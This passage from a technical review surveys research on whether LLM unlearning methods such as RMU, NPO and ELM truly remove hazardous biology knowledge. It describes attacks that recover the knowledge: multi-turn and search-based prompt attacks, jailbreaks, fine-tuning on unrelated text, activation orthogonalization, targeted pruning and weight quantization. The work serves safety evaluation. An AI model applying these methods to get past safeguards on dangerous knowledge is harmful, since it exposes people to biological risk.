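Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, combined automated and conversational attacks. Besides a version of Łucki and colleagues' search, they used one attack that works towards the answer over several turns of conversation and another that puts an invented earlier conversation into the prompt. They recorded the highest accuracy that any attack reached. Along with RMU, NPO and ELM, they tested SimNPO, which simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad, which tries to take training steps that don't disturb the retain set. Their WMDP-Bio results were:

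| Method | Llama-3-8B: before → worst case | Recovered share | Zephyr-7B: before → worst case | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% → 28.1% | 7% | 31.7% → 36.4% | 14% |
| ELM | 33.2% → 49.1% | 44% | 26.6% → 54.1% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% → 54.2% | 62% | 25.3% → 51.7% | 65% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% → 60.1% | 79% | 45.6% → 41.4% | none |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% → 62.5% | 84% | 30.7% → 47.4% | 47% |

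Before the attacks, the WMDP-Bio scores of all five methods on Llama-3-8B were within about eight points of one another, but afterwards they spanned 34 points. A WMDP-Bio score measured without attacks therefore appears to be a poor guide to how well a method withstands prompts.

RMU resisted prompts on Llama-3-8B, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%. Diamant and colleagues also used a language model to help write 100 harmless questions on topics close to the dangerous ones, and the RMU model's accuracy on these fell from 100% to 26%. A model this badly damaged can answer few questions correctly, dangerous or not, which would explain its resistance. That explanation doesn't work for Zephyr-7B, where RMU lowered the MMLU score by only one point, although accuracy on the nearby questions still fell from 98% to 47%.

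For Zephyr-7B, these results conflict with those of Łucki and colleagues. In the earlier tests, RMU was the easiest of three methods to undo, and its accuracy rose to 53.9%. In the later tests, it was the hardest to undo of the four methods that had worked properly before the attacks, and its accuracy reached only 36.4%, even though the attacks included a search based on the earlier one. The recovered share for NPO, which Łucki and colleagues had thought showed signs of deeper unlearning, rose from 47% in the earlier tests to 65% in the later ones. The two groups may have used different settings for the unlearning, the search or both. The higher figure for each method matters more for safety, because one successful prompt shows that recovery is possible, while a weaker result may mean only that the search was less thorough or less lucky.

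Automated searches can also overstate recovery. Diamant and colleagues tried another method, in which a language model writes the attack prompts, but dropped it because the prompts often contained clues to the answer. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) evolved a separate prompt for each of 100 sampled WMDP-Bio questions and report success on 31% to 93% of them, depending on the unlearning method. However, their search was given the correct answers, and they did not include RMU in this test.

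The large differences between methods also appear outside biology. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares seven methods on 40 questions about invented authors, and a single preparatory exchange with the model completely undid SimNPO. Another attack in the comparison supplied two true facts about the author in the prompt, so some of what it elicited may not have come from the model's memory. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) reports that a widely known jailbreak weakened every method it covers. NPO still withheld the forgotten facts, but its replies became so incoherent that this is weak evidence of successful unlearning.

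### How much effort recovery takes

The evidence so far suggests that a skilled tester can recover much more from an RMU model than a casual user can. Łucki and colleagues also tried simple jailbreaks on their RMU model, including paraphrases, translations into less common languages and harmful examples, but none of them helped much. Their successful search required the weights of both the unlearned and the original model, and an understanding of how RMU works. For ELM, adding a fixed piece of irrelevant text to the prompt was enough to recover knowledge.

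The search requires the model's weights, but it produces ordinary text that anyone can copy and use without them. The provider of a closed model would therefore want to know whether text found on an open model also works on theirs. The best evidence comes from another attack, in which Łucki and colleagues slightly changed the spelling of the questions. Changes at regular intervals had little effect on accuracy. When they used the RMU model's activations to choose where to make the changes, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model's score on the same altered questions.

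They then gave these questions to models that had not been used to choose the changes. The NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B also revealed more knowledge, and accuracy rose by up to 29% for an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same family as Zephyr-7B. Some prompt attacks thus carry over from one unlearned model to another, but how well they would work on a closed commercial model is unknown.

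More capable models may be easier to attack with disguised questions. Łucki and colleagues considered disguising a question as a small puzzle, so that the early layers, where RMU acts, would not detect anything dangerous. They gave up because Zephyr-7B couldn't solve the puzzle, but many of today's far more capable models could solve it easily. Even the tests from 2026 used models released in 2023 or 2024 with at most 8 billion weights, so RMU's measured resistance to simple prompts may not hold for the models people use now.

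## Recovery by fine-tuning on related and unrelated data

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any fact it draws out was either in the prompt or already in the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which makes its results harder to interpret. If an unlearned model scores higher on WMDP-Bio after training on virology papers, it may have learned from the papers, or the training may have restored access to knowledge the model had kept. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call the first case "learning" and the second "relearning".

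Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it matters for safety. Łucki and colleagues accept that further training can always teach a model a subject again, but an attacker who wants to teach a model dangerous biology must already have the dangerous texts. If the knowledge is only hidden, harmless texts may be enough to recover it.

### Telling release from teaching

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can help distinguish knowledge that stayed in the weights from knowledge the model relearned. Suppose an unlearned model can't name the receptor a certain virus binds to, and a tester then trains it on articles about medieval cathedrals. If it can now name the receptor, the weights must have already held the answer, because the articles couldn't have supplied it.

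Real experiments are less clear-cut. Harmless biology papers may help a model work out answers it never knew, and training on multiple-choice questions may make it better at taking tests. The best safeguard is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge:

released knowledge = accuracy of the unlearned model after training − accuracy of a model that never had the knowledge after the same training.

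Anything learned from the fine-tuning data should raise the scores of both the unlearned model and a model trained from scratch without the forget set, so only the difference between their scores counts as evidence of stored knowledge. Training a second language model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most experiments on language models rely on carefully chosen fine-tuning data instead.

### Ten harmless examples

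Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 examples, some from the forget set and some from a retain set of harmless biology papers. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before | After ten retain-set examples | Recovered share | After five forget-set examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | 62.4% | 94% |
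| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | 57.3% | 81% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | 47.4% | 51% |

After fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models completely recovered what they had unlearned. Fine-tuning on ten examples lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, so an attacker can undo the unlearning with little damage to the model.

Ten biology texts can't contain the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. For RMU and DPO, the harmless examples also worked about as well as the dangerous ones, though the number of examples differed. All of these results except NPO's with forget-set examples beat the same researchers' best result with prompts.

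The comparison between methods is flawed because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on running text but the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions. Those two models had been trained to avoid the correct letter, so fine-tuning on harmless questions may simply restore their tendency to choose it.

The recovery still counts against the claim that NPO removes knowledge, because the habit is of little use to a model that doesn't know which letter is right. But practice can also teach a model tricks, such as always choosing the longest option, which scores 46% on this benchmark. The NPO model reached only 47.4% after five forget-set examples, so that score alone is weak evidence that fine-tuning released knowledge. The complete recovery after 1,000 examples is much stronger evidence. So is the RMU result, because fine-tuning on running text gives no practice at multiple choice.

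The RMU score of 61.6% shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not that the model can explain it to a user. Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice accuracy by fine-tuning RMU models, but they couldn't get the models to complete sentences properly. They also found that the attack worked much better if the attacker knew which layer RMU had changed.

Later work confirms that RMU is easy to reverse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B restored an average of 27 points after RMU and 30 after Adaptive RMU across biology and cybersecurity. Some models in the same comparison regained little, but only because unlearning had already wrecked their general behaviour. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), newer variants of RMU also recover fully after fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set or similar to it.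 Che and colleagues undid the methods they tested within 16 training steps.

### Ordinary web pages

Harmless biology papers still share a subject with the forget set. Doshi and Cooper Stickland went further and used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. After 1,000 steps of training, their unlearned models scored as follows on WMDP-Bio:

| Model | Original | After training on web pages |
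|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 72.0% |

In most cases, 100 steps were reportedly enough. Counting unanswered questions as wrong matters much less here than it did for prompts, because guessing could not bring a model to 66%. Filling in guesses for the questions left unanswered before the attack gives recovered shares of 98% to 104%.

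Some of the web pages used for training probably concerned biology. But it seems unlikely that such a small sample could teach the answers to the benchmark's specialist questions, and do so equally well for two models and two unlearning methods. Doshi and Cooper Stickland conclude that unlearning adds a filter and leaves the information in place.

This is a problem for anyone who publishes an unlearned model, because a user who fine-tunes it to write marketing copy might accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge of biology.

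### Public articles on the same subject

Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who picks harmless texts that are close to the target. They chose 15 benchmark questions, found public articles on what the questions mentioned, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background. They then used a language model to check the passages and removed any that contained an answer.

They then asked 70 questions without the options and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs. In a separate test on Zephyr-7B, they trained only small added matrices. NPO lowered the grade from 5.92 to 1, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08.

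Open questions are closer to what an attacker would ask, but these grades are less reliable evidence of knowledge than multiple-choice scores. When asked about smart home security, the unlearned model produced meaningless fragments and got a 1. After fine-tuning, it wrote a misspelled and rather general essay and got a 6, while the original model got a 7. Much of the rise in the average grade may come from the model writing coherently again. A grader that rewards relevance could also give high grades to fluent but wrong answers, like those that Łucki and colleagues got from their RMU model.

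Their experiments with names give clearer evidence. In one, they trained a model on the Harry Potter books and then made it forget them. The unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. They then fine-tuned it on one of the books, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" deleted. After 400 steps, the model gave the correct answer, "Hermione Granger". After 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge", so more training doesn't always recover more.

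### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger built a test in which the training data can be close to the forgotten material without giving any of it away. It works like this:

1. Choose facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. Knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Divide the facts into five groups of 157. Call four of the groups T and the remaining one V.
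3. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
4. Train the unlearned model on the 628 facts in T, with the correct answers.
5. Test it on the 157 facts in V.

So the attacker learns a lot about what the developer wanted to hide, but none of the answers in V. If unlearning had removed the facts, the model's accuracy on V would be no better than chance.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) and training on wrong answers. Besides the years, they used groups of MMLU subjects and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. They applied unlearning to plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

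This figure is the unlearned model's score after the attack as a percentage of the original model's score. It doesn't subtract the score that was left after unlearning, so it doesn't show that the attack regained 88% of what the model had lost. For example, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 57% after the attack. If unlearning had first lowered the score to 30%, the attack would have recovered about 78% of the loss. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge and scored 25% by guessing would still have a recovery rate of 38%.

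One advantage of the rate is that the original model gets the same retraining as the unlearned one. Any multiple-choice skill the retraining teaches should help both models, so it is unlikely to explain why the unlearned one catches up. Each accuracy could be off by up to 5.5 points, and Deeb and Roger reported the best of several learning rates, which slightly favours the attacker. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

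They also checked that the test gives the right answer in two cases where they knew what the model contained. In one, they randomly invented five groups of names and birth years, none of which the model had been taught, and then trained it on four of them (T). It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth (V), close to the 25% expected from guessing, so training on T doesn't teach V.

For the opposite case, they needed a model that was certain to have hidden knowledge. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

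Unlearning's one apparent success also involved the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays in the ordinary way and then tried to remove them, RMU again failed, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never seen the birthdays would get about the same rate, so these two methods may have removed them.

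Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. Knowledge of biology, by contrast, comes from the original training, so tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look better than it is. These tests include the popular one with 200 invented authors, on which NPO did very well. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one set of added facts.

Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more because of how the methods forget than because the retain loss, which protects other knowledge, discourages deeper changes. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years. It often did so even when unlearning used no retain loss.

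Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Retraining after RMU raised accuracy on cybersecurity from 28.7% to 54.6%, recovering 90% of the accuracy lost. On biology, it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 49.8%, recovering only 62%, but RMU had also cut that model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so general damage may explain some of the shortfall.

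Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss hidden knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because training on some facts might then not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because a skill doesn't divide into independent pieces.

### A model that never saw the data

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare an unlearned classifier with one that was never trained on the forgotten data. This comparison is mostly missing for language models. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. They applied an unlearning method to 500 pictures of airplanes, then fine-tuned the classifier on the other 49,500 pictures. They also trained a second classifier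 from scratch without the 500 pictures and gave it the same fine-tuning.

A classifier can recognize an ordinary airliner as an airplane even if it never saw that particular photo in training, so a correct label doesn't show whether it has forgotten the photo. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose unusual pictures that a classifier trained without them labeled correctly less than half the time.

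After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, about the same as for a classifier that had never seen them, so unlearning appeared to have worked. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% for several methods, including a version of the circuit-breaking method that Zou and colleagues designed for language models. The comparison classifier stayed at about 50%.

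Almost the entire rise of about 50 points came from information that unlearning had left in the weights. Training on the 4,500 other airplanes in the retain set might well help a classifier recognize odd ones, but the retrained classifier was trained on the same airplanes and didn't improve. The result was the same when the forgotten pictures came from all ten categories.

Recovery was also stronger because the classifier had already been trained on the fine-tuning pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new pictures of the same kind, recovery was somewhat weaker. An attacker rarely has a language model's exact training data, but ordinary web pages are probably similar to much of it and may include some of it.

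The experiment is weaker evidence of how much training a language model would need to recover unlearned knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on the whole retain set, whereas Łucki and colleagues used ten examples. Siddiqui and colleagues also studied memory of individual pictures, while dangerous knowledge is spread over many texts and overlaps with harmless knowledge. Researchers are starting to use the comparison with a retrained model in other fields. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies it to models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and notes that Deeb and Roger had named the lack of a reliable reference as the open problem.

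### Why unrelated data might work

Deeb and Roger propose that unlearning gives a model a general tendency to suppress certain facts. Training on some of those facts weakens the tendency, so the model can produce the others again. This would also explain why attacks aimed at biology could bring back cybersecurity knowledge in *Beyond Forgetting*. But it doesn't explain Doshi and Cooper Stickland's results, since ordinary web pages contain few of the suppressed facts. RMU's retain loss had also kept the model's activations on Wikipedia text nearly unchanged, so there is no obvious reason why training on more such text should weaken the suppression.

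#### Shared subject or shared wording

Hu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning restores whatever the model associates with the fine-tuning data. To test this, they taught a model long lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. With three appearances it did so 23% of the time, and with one, never. Less related text was less effective, with women's names restoring the pair 20% of the time and gibberish 9%, compared with 0% without fine-tuning.

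The experiment shows that association can cause recovery, but in a very artificial setting. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, extended the idea to realistic texts and reported that recovery was greater when the training texts were more relevant to the forgotten subject.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sets of texts in that comparison differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on the larger ones. When they allowed every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

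They argue that the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more than their subject. To test the two separately, they made a model forget ten invented authors and then tried to recover the authors' names. Training the model on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, brought back none of the names in one test. Training it on questions about the names of different authors brought back as many as 80%.

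They attribute this to the answers' similar openings, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made this opening unlikely but had less effect on the name that followed. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any further training. When they reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, supplying the opening eventually stopped working.

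This is good evidence for short, repetitive answers that a model learned by fine-tuning, but the evidence for dangerous biology is thinner. Yoon and colleagues took passages from a paper on enzymes, replaced the key terms with absurd ones such as "caravans" and "kayaks", and found that training on the result restored nearly all the forgotten information. But the altered text still named one of the enzymes that the test questions were about. Training on questions that matched the form of the test but contained no biology worked less well, so shared subject matter may have contributed to the recovery.

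If wording does matter, that would help explain why training on multiple-choice questions restored so much in Łucki and colleagues' NPO and DPO models. It would explain less about RMU, which recovered after training on texts that looked nothing like the test. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains mathematically how related texts might restore forgotten knowledge, but only for knowledge added by fine-tuning.

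#### Small and easily reversed changes

Other explanations concern the change that unlearning makes to the model, so they can apply to training data of any kind. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the weights before and after unlearning. The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights least, and those that had moved them further generally resisted reversal better. They also mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For the easily reversed methods, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, whereas it collapsed partway when the original classifier's weights were mixed with those of the classifier retrained from scratch.

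They then tested the idea directly by designing methods that push the weights away from their starting point. These methods resisted fine-tuning much better, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the most resistant ones also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. One method that put a barrier between the two sets of weights without moving them far did less well. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) disputes that distance alone can predict resistance in language models. It also reports that a model can appear robust to training on the retain set and still return most of the forgotten content once the attacker adds forget-set data. Fine-tuning on harmless data is therefore useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't show the worst an attacker could do.

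Xiao and colleagues look at activations instead of weights. Activations vary a great deal from text to text in a few directions and only slightly in many others. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the few directions with large variation, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Their simplified theory gives the fraction of the change that fine-tuning reverses in a given direction as

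fraction reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

This could explain why the subject of the training data matters so little, since very different texts may share the directions in which activations vary most. But the theory assumes this overlap, and Xiao and colleagues' main experiments use training data from the forget set. No one has compared all these explanations on the same language models with the same unrelated data.

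Whether unrelated data can reverse unlearning matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Yoon and colleagues note that a company might reject training data on a forbidden subject but would struggle to spot harmless data with the same sentence patterns. If almost any text can reverse unlearning, screening customers' data by subject would protect even less.

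## Recovery by editing activations, pruning or rounding weights

Someone who has a model's weights can change the model without training it, by altering its activations as it runs, setting some of the weights to zero, or storing all the weights less precisely. None of these edits trains the model on biology, so if it then correctly answers questions it got wrong before, the answers must already have been in its weights.

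### Reading activations without changing them

The *logit lens* reads a model's activations without changing them or the weights. A model normally turns its activations into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to the activations of an earlier layer, to show which token is most probable at that point. If the model has already computed that the answer is B, B may rank first there, even if later layers suppress it.

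Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Zephyr-7B and its three protected versions. In the original model, they could read the right answers from layer 19. For each protected version, they reported the highest WMDP-Bio accuracy of any layer, which was 48.2% for DPO, 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. The DPO model evidently still computes many right answers in earlier layers but doesn't output them. The RMU result is barely above the 29.9% that the model scores without the logit lens, and picking the best of 32 layers could account for the difference.

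They concluded that unlearning clears knowledge from the activations more effectively than refusal training does. But like the linear probe results, this doesn't show what the weights contain. RMU replaces the activations with noise at layer 7, twelve layers before the answer would become readable. The later layers don't receive a usable representation of the question, so they don't compute an answer for the logit lens to find. To learn whether those layers could still produce the answer, a tester has to give them usable activations.

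### Subtracting the direction of the noise

*Orthogonalization* finds the direction in which the activations of the protected and unprotected models differ, then subtracts each activation's component along that direction.

Suppose again that activations are two numbers long and that RMU's target is (3.9, 5.2). Two dangerous questions might produce these activations:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
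|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (−0.1, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Protected model | (3.5, 5.5) | (4.3, 4.9) | (3.9, 5.2) |
| Protected model after the edit | (−0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.3) | (0, 0) |

The averages for the two models differ by (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6. Dividing by the length gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The edit then replaces every activation a with

a − (a·d)d.

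For the first question, a·d is 3.5 × 0.6 + 5.5 × 0.8 = 6.5. The edit therefore subtracts 6.5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.9, 5.2), and leaves (−0.4, 0.3).

In the protected model, the activations for the two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the later layers receive inputs that point in almost the same direction. After the edit, the two activations point in opposite directions. The edit doesn't restore the original activations exactly, because it also removes the small component they had along d. In this example that component was the same for both questions, so nothing useful was lost. In a real model, the edit may well delete information that the model needs.

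Orthogonalization can be done by changing activations and leaving the weights unchanged, but a chatbot user can't do this. Activations exist only on the machine that runs the model, while it processes a prompt. To change them, an attacker needs the weights so they can run the model on a machine they control.

Łucki and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each layer, using dangerous questions and the original model. Removing these directions gave the following results:

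| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio: before → after | Recovered share | MMLU: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% → 64.7% | 101% | 57.1% → 57.3% |
| DPO | 27.9% → 50.7% | 62% | 49.7% → 46.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% → 45.1% | 45% | 52.1% → 45.6% |

With the edit, the RMU model scored slightly above the original model's 64.4%. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply answers to individual questions. Knowledge of the subject must therefore have remained in the later layers.

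Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had earlier tried a simpler version on the same RMU model. They also used the original model, but removed the same direction at every layer. This raised accuracy to 54.2%, a recovered share of 70%. They concluded that RMU is mostly shallow, with noise covering up most of the knowledge, but that it also has a deeper effect that remains when the noise is removed. The later result is evidence against the deeper effect, at least for biology, because removing a separate direction at each layer recovered the rest of the lost accuracy.

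RMU's suppression is also highly localized. Łucki and colleagues recovered all the lost accuracy by removing directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers RMU had trained. Removing them at layer 7 alone raised accuracy to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, editing a single layer never raised accuracy above about 38%, so these methods seem to spread the suppression over much of the model.

This may be one reason why NPO held up better, but the edit also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by 6.5 points, so it may have destroyed some of the knowledge that didn't come back. On cybersecurity, removing a direction at every layer broke the NPO model, reducing its MMLU score to 25.6%. When the researchers instead removed one direction at one layer, the model kept an MMLU score of 55.4% and its cybersecurity score rose slightly, from 32.7% to 35.0%. A tester who had tried only the every-layer edit could have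 mistaken the damage it caused for successful unlearning.

#### Without the original model

Łucki and colleagues repeated the test using only the unlearned model, since a real attacker may not have the original. They compared its activations on dangerous questions with its activations on harmless text, either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio, Wikipedia | Recovered share | WMDP-Bio, MMLU | Recovered share |
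|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.5% | 66% | 54.6% | 72% |
| DPO | 47.8% | 55% | 56.1% | 77% |
| NPO | 49.4% | 57% | 42.2% | 36% |

For RMU, the attack recovers all of the lost accuracy with the original model and most of it without. For NPO, the best result without the original model was higher than the 45.1% reached with it. The result for DPO was also higher than in the main test, but a second run with the original model reached 56.1% too, so the exact figures depend on details of the procedure. The attack without the original model also damaged RMU's general ability more, lowering its MMLU score to 52.4% or 53.7%.

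*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a similar result with steering, which pushes activations along chosen directions. Steering made the RMU version of Zephyr-7B answer questions about biology and cybersecurity coherently and knowledgeably. Steering failed on a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The model kept giving invented details, including the wrong author. It may have lost the facts, or its knowledge may lie along directions that nobody tried.

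### Removing the weights that suppress knowledge

Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero. In *targeted* pruning, the tester looks for the weights responsible for a particular behaviour. Łucki and colleagues borrowed a technique that other researchers had used to find the parts of a model on which safety training depends. They used it to estimate how much each weight matters for forget-set texts and for general questions from MMLU. They then pruned weights that mattered for the forget-set texts but not for the general questions.

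| Version of Zephyr-7B | Weights removed | WMDP-Bio: before → after | Recovered share | MMLU: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9% → 54.0% | 70% | 57.1% → 56.5% |
| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 62% | 49.7% → 50.4% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5% → 40.4% | 31% | 52.1% → 50.0% |

The paper describes the technique as a search for weights that store only hazardous knowledge. But removing those weights made the models better at answering the dangerous questions, so most of the removed weights must have been suppressing knowledge. Because deleting weights can't add a fact to a model, the improvement is good evidence that the facts were still there.

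Targeted pruning doesn't require the original model, and it damaged the NPO model less than orthogonalization did. But it recovered less knowledge from the RMU and NPO models, possibly because a weight can both suppress knowledge and serve a useful function, and deleting it removes both.

General-purpose pruning, by contrast, aims to make a model cheaper to run by removing the weights that contribute least to its output on ordinary text. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) combined two such methods with RMU on Llama-3-8B, and scores on dangerous questions stayed near chance even with a quarter of the weights removed. But these methods don't target the weights that suppress knowledge and may well leave them in place. A developer who reports that unlearning "survives pruning" may have run only this weaker test.

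### Rounding the weights

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 8 billion of them takes up about 16 gigabytes. With 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop, but the software has to round each weight to one of only 16 values.

Most people who quantize a model, which rounds its weights, want it to run faster or fit on their computer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call such compression "nearly universal". If rounding restores dangerous knowledge, users could undo the unlearning without knowing that anyone had applied it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no special prompts or further training.

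#### The first evidence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, were the first to study closely whether rounding a model's weights restores unlearned knowledge. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on news articles or the Harry Potter books and then has to unlearn them. They tested gradient ascent and NPO (designed by a different group), each with two kinds of retain loss. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

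MUSE also includes a model that never trained on the texts to be forgotten, so it is possible to check how much of the recovery came from stored knowledge. These are the results for the Harry Potter books, with the retain loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's:

| Model | Reciting passages: full precision → 4 bits | Answering questions: full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
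| Before unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
| After gradient ascent | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
| After NPO | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 |

The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the model's wording matches the correct text. Rounding clearly brought back the ability to recite the books, since the comparison model scored only 13.6. The evidence from questions is weaker. The rounded unlearned models scored about ten points higher than the comparison model, but rounding also sharply lowered the original model's score, to 36.8. For dangerous biology, answering questions matters more than reciting a paper word for word.

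#### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Zhang and colleagues blame the small size of the changes that unlearning makes. Developers use low learning rates and retain losses to protect the rest of the model, so most weights hardly move. With N bits, quantization replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

In their example, the largest weight in a group is 200, which is far larger than real weights. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning had moved a weight from 10 to 12, rounding would erase the change. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.56, so the two values would stay distinct, at 9.4 and 12.5. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise explains that if most weights round to the values they would have had without unlearning, the rounded model is practically the original one.

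This can't be the full explanation. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 2 will carry 8% of them across a boundary, and each of those will jump by 25. The average change is still 2, so rounding spreads the effect of unlearning unevenly across the weights but doesn't cancel it. The original model had also learned the Harry Potter books through fine-tuning, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as the unlearning. If rounding erased small changes, it should have erased much of that learning too, but the rounded model could still reproduce most of the passages.

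Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer an explanation that fits this better. If rounding changes the weights W by a small amount E, the loss becomes approximately

L(W + E) ≈ L(W) + g·E + ½ EᵀHE,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H describes how sharply the loss curves. They plotted the losses around an unlearned model and found that the forget loss rose steeply in the directions they tried, while the retain loss was much flatter. On this account, forgetting depends on the weights having almost exactly the right values, so the random errors from rounding disturb it more than they disturb ordinary knowledge. The plot covers only one benchmark and two random directions, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

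Both groups also tried to fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, while Wang and colleagues imitated rounding during unlearning and updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With Wang and colleagues' method, NPO's score on questions about the forgotten news articles after rounding fell from 51.4 to 34.3, compared with 36.0 for a rounded model never trained on the articles. The method also lowered the score for knowledge the model should have kept, from 48.2 to 37.2. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in a few layers and reports that more of the changes remain after rounding.

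#### Dangerous biology seems less affected

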